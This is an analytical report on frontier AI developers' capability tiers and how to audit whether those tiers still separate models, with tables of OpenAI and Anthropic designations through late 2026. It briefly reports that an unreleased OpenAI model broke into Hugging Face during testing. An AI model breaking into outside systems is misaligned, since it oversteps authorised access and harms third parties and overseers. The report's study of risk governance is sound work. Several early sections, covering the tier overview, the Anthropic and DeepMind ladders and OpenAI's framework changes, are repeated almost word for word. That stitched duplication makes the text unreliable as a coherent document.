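# Ceiling effects in AI capability tiers: how to tell whether a tier system still separates models

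## How developers sort AI models into capability tiers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety policies in which they sort those models into capability tiers. Each tier is a level of dangerous ability in a single domain of risk, such as biology or cybersecurity. The higher a model's tier, the more safeguards the developer has promised to apply to it.

In July 2026 OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models. Sol was the flagship, Terra a capable model at a lower price, and Luna the fastest and cheapest to run. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, described the range as including both the most powerful and the most affordable models OpenAI had yet made. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the models, treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement. The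 tiers therefore don't distinguish Sol from Luna, even though the two are quite different products.

OpenAI may have classified all three models correctly. If each could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, each belongs in High, regardless of price. But when most new models are in the same tier, the label no longer distinguishes between them.

### The ladders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

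Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the first of these tier systems in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic named the tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later.

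The policy has changed a good deal since then. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions, the latest of which is 3.3, from May 2026. By version 2.0, in October 2024, "ASL-3" had become the name of a standard of protection. If a model reached certain capability thresholds (written descriptions of the abilities that separate one tier from the next), Anthropic had to raise its safeguards to the ASL-3 Security Standard, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard or both. The Security Standard protects the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, from theft, while the Deployment Standard guards against misuse by customers by filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring afterwards. "An ASL-3 model" therefore came to mean a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 protection, so the label describes Anthropic's conduct as much as the model.

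In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it split its AI research threshold into two. It completely rewrote its policy for version 3.0 in February 2026. Since 2026 it has used two thresholds for chemical and biological ability, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It revised CB-2 again in May 2026, so assessments made before and after that change may not be comparable.

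Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protection. In the September 2025 version, most domains had only one such level, so they had just two tiers, below the level and at it.

### OpenAI's ladder, from four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each domain. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A medium model gave experts meaningful help. A high model either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to make a weapon. Critical covered several worse cases, including a model that could run the whole process of making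 a threat without human intervention.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) kept only the High and Critical levels. According to the change log, OpenAI removed "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the remaining levels as two clear thresholds, each tied to specific commitments.

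| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
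| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running |

Two thresholds make three tiers, because a model can also fall below High. The lowest tier has no name and is easy to overlook.

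OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework kept the labels High and Critical but changed their meanings, so a "high" rating from 2024 and a High rating from 2026 are on different scales. In 2023, a model counted as high if it enabled an expert to develop a new but weak threat, a case the 2025 definition leaves out. The revision also lowered the Critical threshold in cybersecurity from exploits "across all software projects" to exploits in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and replaced the model autonomy domain with self-improvement, leaving other parts of autonomy for further research.

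Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had earlier ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate precautions. The policy loosened less than this suggests. In 2023, OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards, and the release limit applied to the second score, so OpenAI could release a highly capable model if safeguards lowered its score to medium. Under the 2025 text, High describes the capability itself, so a model stays High regardless of its safeguards. I therefore expect more models to accumulate in the High tier.

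## How developers sort AI models into capability tiers

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish safety policies in which they sort those models into capability tiers. Each tier is a level of dangerous ability in one domain of risk, such as biology or cybersecurity. A developer's tiers for one domain form a ladder, and the developer promises more protection for models on higher tiers.

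In July 2026 OpenAI released three models under the name GPT-5.6. Sol was the flagship, Terra a capable model at a lower price, and Luna the fastest and cheapest to run. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, described the range as including both the most powerful and the most affordable models OpenAI had yet made. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the models, treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in AI self-improvement. These tiers therefore don't distinguish Sol from Luna, even though customers would find them quite different products.

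OpenAI may have classified all three models correctly. Each belongs in High if it could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, whatever its price. But when most new models land in the same tier, readers can no longer use the label to tell them apart.

### The ladders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, naming them after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, ASL-2 models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

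The policy has changed a good deal since then. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions, the latest being 3.3, from May 2026. By version 2.0, in October 2024, "ASL-3" had become the name of a standard of protection. Once a model reached certain capability thresholds (written descriptions of the ability that separates one tier from the next), Anthropic had to raise its safeguards to the ASL-3 Security Standard or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The first protects the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, against theft. The second protects against misuse by customers by filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring afterwards. "An ASL-3 model" therefore came to mean a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 protection, so the label describes Anthropic's conduct as much as the model.

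In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and it split its threshold for AI research into two. It completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. Since 2026 Anthropic has used two thresholds for chemical and biological ability, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It revised CB-2 in May 2026, so verdicts from before and after the revision may rest on different definitions.

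Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protection. In the September 2025 version, most domains had only one such level, so they could separate models into just two tiers, those that had reached the level and those that hadn't.

### OpenAI's ladder, from four levels to two

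OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels in each domain: low, medium, high and critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A medium model gave experts meaningful help. A high model either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to make a weapon. Critical covered several worse cases, including a model that could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

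OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) kept only two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI explained in the change log that it removed "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. It described the remaining levels as two clear thresholds that map to specific commitments in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

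| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the full cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
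| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running |

Two thresholds make three tiers, because a model can also fall below High. That lowest tier has no name and is easy to forget when counting.

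OpenAI's 2025 revision kept the labels High and Critical but changed their meanings. In 2023, a model counted as high if it enabled an expert to develop a new but weak threat, a case the 2025 definition of High doesn't cover. In cybersecurity, Critical used to require exploits "across all software projects". Since 2025 it has required them in many hardened critical systems, which is a lower bar. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and narrowed the model autonomy domain to self-improvement. A "high" rating from 2024 is therefore on a different scale from a High rating from 2026.

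Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. This change is smaller than it sounds, because in 2023 OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards and applied the release limit to the second score. OpenAI could therefore release a highly capable model once safeguards had lowered its score to medium. Under the 2025 text, High describes the ability itself, so a model stays High whatever safeguards OpenAI adds.

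### The ladder in force in November 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so because it had found that Astra, a model then in preparation, might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and because during testing one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

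OpenAI had apparently not published its new Preparedness Framework by mid-November. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level, and links to the April 2025 framework as the basis. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. That framework may or may not be the new Preparedness Framework. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework.

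Meanwhile OpenAI kept using the two old labels. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company rated its new security model Critical, whereas the predecessor had been rated High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has separate sections of tests for High and Critical in biology, for Critical alone in cybersecurity, and for High alone in self-improvement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day later, describes safety cases and a review at each stage of development as new processes. This evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests that the tiers in the table above are the ones in force.

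In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. As far as the public record shows, Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated the framework.

OpenAI has a second set of tiers, numbered 1 to 3, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In biology, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly. Tier 1 broadly describes the bottom tier, which has no name in the first set. In cybersecurity, it ranges from help no better than public sources to material technical assistance with live attacks that use known methods.

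### What a designation asserts

A designation is a developer's published statement that a model belongs to a tier, or that the developer treats it as belonging there. No model has a single overall tier. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has a separate designation for each domain, and what High requires depends on the domain. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, High in biology requires security controls and, before outsiders get access, safeguards against misuse. High in cybersecurity requires both, plus safeguards against the model misbehaving during large-scale internal use at OpenAI. High in self-improvement requires only the security controls. Critical in any domain requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

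The first purpose of a tier is to trigger safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this an "if-then" relationship: if a measure of risk reaches a set value, a matching measure of protection must reach its own set value. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median company scored 18%. One weakness was that companies often define their thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable condition.

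Tiers also inform people outside the company, and this use now has legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The last use of tiers is to compare models, developers or years, and developers have the least reason to preserve it. OpenAI, for example, dropped its low and medium tiers, which were useful for comparing models, because they didn't trigger any action.

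To decide a model's designation, OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset scores that indicate the model may be near a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence, can ask for deeper study, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership makes the final judgement, which the tests inform but do not determine.

A developer can place a model in a tier without proof that it has the relevant capability. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI states that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, "even in the absence of direct evidence". This is a precautionary designation. The limits of the tests contribute to this practice. OpenAI explains that failing some tests can help rule out a threshold, but passing them does not prove that a model has crossed it.

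"This model is High" can therefore mean that the model has the ability, that the developer could not rule it out, or that the developer applies the safeguards for High. Usually all three are true, but not always. In August 2026 OpenAI believed only that Astra might reach Critical. By 1 September, after further evaluations, it believed that Astra did. OpenAI's view could have changed in this way without any change in Astra.

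Anthropic has taken extra precautions with a model without designating it as having crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, the kind of report it would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Recording only the designation would group Opus 4.6 with models that came nowhere near the threshold.

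The GPT-5.6 models show a third combination. Sol, Terra and Luna have the same designations, but OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile. The company evidently used more detailed information about the models than a High designation conveys.

### Ceiling effects, floor effects and resolution

Suppose a teacher marks essays from E to A-plus but never gives an A-plus. In a strong class, 24 of the 30 pupils get an A, though their essays are not equally good. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of differences between cases because many of them receive the highest value given in practice, which here is A even though the scale includes A-plus. If the teacher then sets a topic far too hard for the class and 24 pupils get an E, the differences among those pupils are lost at the bottom of the scale, which is a floor effect.

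A tier system's resolution is how finely it separates the models being sorted. It depends on those models as well as on the tiers. Similarly, a teacher whose grades barely separate one class might, with the same grading habits, spread a more mixed class from E to A. Measuring resolution therefore requires a list of models and the tiers they received, not just the policy document that defines the tiers.

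The ratings of Sol, Terra and Luna show both a ceiling effect and a floor effect. As of July 2026, OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, so High was the highest tier any model had received. All three models were rated High in biology and cybersecurity, and all three fell below High in self-improvement. In April 2025, OpenAI had merged the low and medium tiers, which reduced the system's resolution below High but left the number of tiers from High upwards unchanged.

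Astra's designation then raised the ceiling in cybersecurity by one tier. A cluster of models in High is no longer a ceiling effect in the strict sense in cybersecurity, because OpenAI now assigns a higher tier in practice, but those models are still as hard to tell apart as before.

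## Counting which models sit in which tier

An auditor of a tier system starts by listing each model's release date and its tier in each domain. The best source is the system card. The auditor should also note which version of the developer's framework applied, since a tier can keep its name while its definition changes, as High did in April 2025.

To find the share of models in the fullest tier for one domain, count the models in each tier and divide the largest count by the total. A share of 50% means the label splits the models evenly if two tiers are in use, and a share of 100% means it doesn't separate any of them. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding what to count is harder, because reasonable people can get quite different shares from the same system cards.

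### OpenAI's designations, April 2025 to November 2026

The table below covers 23 OpenAI models, starting with the first released under the April 2025 framework. It leaves out mini models, open-weight models and some intermediate versions. A tier in brackets is inferred from neighbouring models, and an auditor should check it against the system card. A dash means the neighbouring models aren't enough to infer a tier.

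| Model | Released | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | August 2025 | High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
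| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | (High) | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | December 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | (High) | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | (High) | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | Early 2026 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | (High) | High | Below High |
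| GPT-5.5 Thinking | Spring 2026 | (High) | (High) | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Second half of 2026 | – | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | (High) | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Autumn 2026 | (High) | – | Below High |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | – | Critical | Below High |
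| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | High | Critical | Below High |

In biology, OpenAI first gave the High designation to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. The *GPT-5 System Card* gave the same designation to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. OpenAI continued to release models below High after o3 and o3-pro, including some in its Instant line of faster models for everyday chat. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that the company treated as High in either biology or cybersecurity. GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant were therefore all below High in both domains.

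When a developer announces its first model in a tier, it also places its earlier models below that tier. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, so every OpenAI model from 2025 goes below High in the cybersecurity column. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High in cybersecurity.

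Two months before GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI cited its results on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden strings. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The announcement didn't place any model in a tier, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max stays below High in the table. The date still matters to an auditor because from then on OpenAI was preparing for a High result before it had tested each new model.

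OpenAI gave Astra the first Critical designation on 1 September 2026, seven months after the first High designation in cybersecurity. In its August warning about Astra, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September. GPT-6 Cyber and both GPT-6.2 models followed in November.

Almost all the models in the self-improvement column are below High. Thezvi's newsletter *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has deployed externally at High in this domain. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released alongside it, is below High.

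### Anthropic's designations

Anthropic (2026) summarises its releases on a page called the Transparency Hub. In the version dated 2 October 2026, the entries since February 2025 give the following tiers for chemical and biological risk.

| Model | Released | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 |
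| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | CB-1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | CB-1 |
| Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | CB-1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | CB-1 |
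| Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | CB-1 |

The list already needs an update. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the company's new model with Claude Fable 5.2, which isn't in the October version of the hub.

Until May 2025 every Claude model was at ASL-2, so the tiers didn't separate any of them. Opus 4 was the first at ASL-3. For the rest of that year the tiers separated Anthropic's larger models, at ASL-3, from two smaller ones at ASL-2, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet models moved up with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line, followed with Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Every 2026 release in the table is at ASL-3 or CB-1, and none has reached CB-2.

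ASL-3 and CB-1 can be counted as one tier despite the change of labels in spring 2026, because the capability behind them is nearly the same. Anthropic described the ASL-3 threshold as significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CB-1 refers to the same people but covers only chemical and biological weapons. The next tier up changed more, so "below ASL-4" in 2025 and "below CB-2" in 2026 are different findings. ASL-4 concerned state weapons programmes, while CB-2 concerns expert-backed teams and damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

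Models at CB-1, the current tier, also differ in the safeguards Anthropic applies to them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have broader biology safeguards, which restrict access to research that people could use for good or harm, while Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 share a narrower set. An auditor who recorded only the tier would miss this difference.

In cybersecurity the auditor should write "no ladder", because Anthropic said in its 2025 entries that its policy had no formal thresholds for cyber capabilities, and its 2026 entries don't report a cyber tier either. Yet Anthropic called Mythos Preview a step-change in cyber capabilities. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Someone reading only the tiers would see no change between the two models. Anthropic gave only a small group of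 partners access to Mythos Preview, and said its scaling policy had not required this restriction.

Wording outside the formal assessments can also mislead. Anthropic deployed both Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, as CB-1. However, Anthropic's entry for Fable 5 describes Mythos 5 as having cyber and biological capabilities that "exceed the safety thresholds we set for ourselves", which an auditor could easily mistake for a CB-2 designation. The designation should come from the passage that applies the policy.

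A count of Google DeepMind's models by tier needs an extra column for alerts. The company sets an alert threshold somewhat below each Critical Capability Level so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the level. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had passed the alert threshold in cybersecurity but had not reached the level. In a tier system with only one level, both models belong in the bottom tier, and without the extra column they would look the same as models that came nowhere near the level.

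### The share in the fullest tier

The next table gives the share of models in the tier with the most models for each half-year. The OpenAI figures include the bracketed tiers and leave out models with a dash, except for GPT-6.1 Sol in cybersecurity in late 2026, which could be High or Critical. Of the other eight models in that period, four are High and four are Critical, so the largest tier has five of the nine models whichever tier GPT-6.1 Sol belongs in.

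| Ladder | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Second half of 2026, so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Below High, 2 of 2 (100%) | High, 5 of 7 (71%) | High, 4 of 5 (80%) | High, 7 of 7 (100%) |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Below High, 2 of 2 (100%) | Below High, 7 of 7 (100%) | High, 4 of 5 (80%) | High or Critical, 5 of 9 (56%) |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | Below High, 2 of 2 (100%) | Below High, 7 of 7 (100%) | Below High, 5 of 5 (100%) | Below High, 8 of 9 (89%) |
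| Anthropic, chemistry and biology | ASL-2, 2 of 3 (67%) | ASL-3, 3 of 4 (75%) | ASL-3 or CB-1, 8 of 8 (100%) | CB-1, 6 of 6 (100%) |

These counts are so small that one more model can move a share by 10 or 20 percentage points. Still, each of the two biology ladders went from a mixture of tiers in late 2025 to a single tier in late 2026.

When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, its High tier was crowded in biology and empty in self-improvement. Neither domain's tiers separated Sol, Terra and Luna, since all three were High in biology and below High in self-improvement. An empty upper tier usually means a crowded lower one, which is easy to miss because developers rarely draw attention to a model being below High.

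With GPT-6.2, the self-improvement tiers separated OpenAI's releases for the first time. Its two newest models, Astra and Sol, are both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and differ only in self-improvement.

The cybersecurity tiers mostly separate older models from newer ones, although the 56% share, the lowest in the table, suggests that they separate models well. Among models with a known tier, all those released in July and August are High and all those released from September on are Critical. The exception is GPT-5.6 Cyber, which has a known tier but no known release date within the half-year. The cyber tier doesn't help a customer choose between the two GPT-6.2 models.

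### Models, versions and families

A system card may cover a single model, several models that share a name, or a new version of a model already in use, so the auditor has to choose one unit to count and use it throughout.

The tier counts for OpenAI's cybersecurity designations from the second half of 2026 depend heavily on whether you count models or versions. Counted by model, High and Critical have four each, and GPT-6.1 Sol is undecided. But *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on updates to that family, describes new August versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the July versions in use in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. If each version in use is counted separately, High has at least six of eleven and is clearly the fullest tier.

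If the auditor instead counts families, placing each in the highest tier that any member reached, GPT-5.6 is High, while GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 are Critical. Critical then leads by two to one among families with a known tier. The auditor could therefore name either High or Critical as the tier with the most entries by choosing whether to count models or families.

Counting by release is also a problem because models released together can be in different tiers. Anthropic launched Opus 4 at ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 together, and the two GPT-6.2 models are in different tiers for self-improvement. Using one row per release would hide the differences an audit is meant to find.

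Anthropic's Mythos and Fable products raise the reverse problem, because Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos is open only to customers in restricted programmes. Anthropic ran the capability evaluations on Mythos 5.1 and applied the results to both. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are also the same model, so the 21 products the hub lists since February 2025 contain only 19 distinct models. The share at ASL-3 or CB-1 is nearly the same whether you count products (18 of 21, or 86%) or models (16 of 19, or 84%).

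A single model can run at several settings. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity because of its results at "xhigh" reasoning effort, where the model reasons at length before it answers, but deployed it at low effort. The designation therefore describes what the model can do at xhigh effort, and the version most people use may be weaker.

Counting each distinct model once works best for most audits. This matches what developers test, avoids double-counting a model sold under two names, and keeps models released together separate. An updated version should get its own row if the developer reassessed it, but the auditor should mark it as an update and report the count with and without updates.

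### Frontier models or all models

Counting only frontier models, the most capable ones a developer has at the time, can produce a ceiling effect by itself. Some auditors will still want to do this because these models carry the most risk and developers test them most thoroughly.

Anthropic released six models between May and December 2025, and four of them (67%) were at ASL-3. The other two, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, were weaker than other Claude models at the time, and leaving them out raises the share to 100%. The tiers did separate Anthropic's frontier models from its smaller ones in 2025, but an auditor who leaves out the smaller models can't see that separation.

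The Instant models have the same effect in OpenAI's biology column. Excluding them raises the share of listed models from the second half of 2025 that are High from five of seven to five of five. By 2026, whether to count such models matters less, because even Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, is High in both biology and cybersecurity, and Haiku 5.5 is at CB-1.

A count of releases also leaves out models that developers have built but not released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so it isn't in the tables, though it could matter to an audit of risk inside the company. GPT-6 Cyber and Claude Mythos 5.1 are in the tables, although only selected customers can use them. Which models to count depends on the purpose of the count. A regulator concerned with internal use needs the unreleased models included, while a business choosing a product needs only those it can buy.

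### Release dates and models in service

The count depends on the period as much as on the population. From February 2025 to October 2026, 86% of Anthropic's products were at ASL-3 or CB-1. In 2025, four products were at ASL-3 and three at ASL-2, while in 2026 all fourteen were in the same tier. A reader who saw only the 86% might conclude that the tier system still separates about one new model in seven from the rest, when it no longer separates any.

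Periods shorter than half-years would show changes sooner, but most half-years have only four to nine models, so many of the counts would be too small to mean much.

An auditor can also count the models in service on a given day, whatever their age. Anthropic has retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1. Of the other 17 products in the hub, 16 (94%) are at ASL-3 or CB-1, and only Haiku 4.5 is at ASL-2. Retiring models raises the share in the higher tier even if the developer never changes a designation, because the oldest models are the most likely to be in the lower tier.

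Counting models by release date shows how the developer is classifying new ones, while counting the models in service shows how much the label helps someone choose among them today.

### Precautionary designations

An auditor also has to decide whether to count precautionary designations. Excluding them can reverse the result, even though it may seem stricter and therefore safer.

Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4 or Opus 4.1 had definitively passed the threshold for ASL-3 protection. In the second half of 2025, three of Anthropic's four models were at ASL-3. Without the precautionary designations, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 would join Haiku 4.5 in the lower tier, which would then hold at least three of the four. The models would be at least as concentrated in one tier as before.

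The same would happen in 2026. Anthropic wrote in its entry for Opus 5 that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passed the threshold for basic weapons capabilities. It had conservatively treated earlier models as passing, and did the same with Opus 5. On the strict count, all six products from the second half of the year would move from CB-1 to "not shown to have reached CB-1", so the ladder would separate them no better than before.

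OpenAI's wording differs from card to card. It is "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High, but it "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models meet the thresholds for Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. The verb is at best a hint about whether a designation is precautionary, since a company may write "treating" for a model it firmly believes has crossed the threshold. The auditor should copy the wording into the table and classify a designation as precautionary only where the developer says the evidence was inconclusive.

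Measures of crowding should include precautionary designations, because readers see these labels and they trigger the same safeguards as the others. Judging what a High designation implies about a model's real capability will later require a separate column for the strength of the evidence.

### Pooled domains, related models and different developers

Pooling a ladder's domains into one total mixes up differences between domains with differences between models. The three GPT-5.6 models have nine designations across three domains, six High and three below High. The pooled share in the fullest tier is 67%, which suggests that the tiers separate these models to some extent. But in each domain the share is 100%, because all three models are in the same tier, so the tiers don't separate them.

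Pooling makes the GPT-6.2 release look even better. Its six designations are two Critical, three High and one below High, so the fullest tier has only half of them. But the two models differ in only one of the three domains. An auditor should calculate a share for each domain and not pool them.

A subtler error is to count fourteen related Anthropic products in one tier as fourteen independent findings, when many of the assessments depend on one another. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was below the higher thresholds because the generally stronger Opus 5.5 was. It assessed Haiku 5.5 for chemical and biological risk with automated tests only, and concluded that the model was below CB-2 partly because stronger models were. Sonnet 4.6 got its ASL-3 designation after a preliminary assessment that compared it with Opus 4.6.

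These comparisons are a sensible way to save effort and may well be right, but an error in assessing one model can spread to several others. If Anthropic were wrong about Opus 5.5, it might be wrong about Sonnet 5.5 for the same reason. OpenAI tested its August versions of Sol and Luna and gave them the same designations as the July versions, so the same caution applies. They add rows to the table but little evidence about whether the High tier can hold different kinds of model. The auditor can mark each designation that rests on a comparison, then check whether the result holds when each group of related models counts only once.

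Finally, tiers from different developers aren't equivalent, even when their wording is similar, as with OpenAI's High in biology and Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold applies only to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Each company also chooses its own tests and decides how cautious to be. A model at High may therefore have considerably different capabilities from a model at CB-1.

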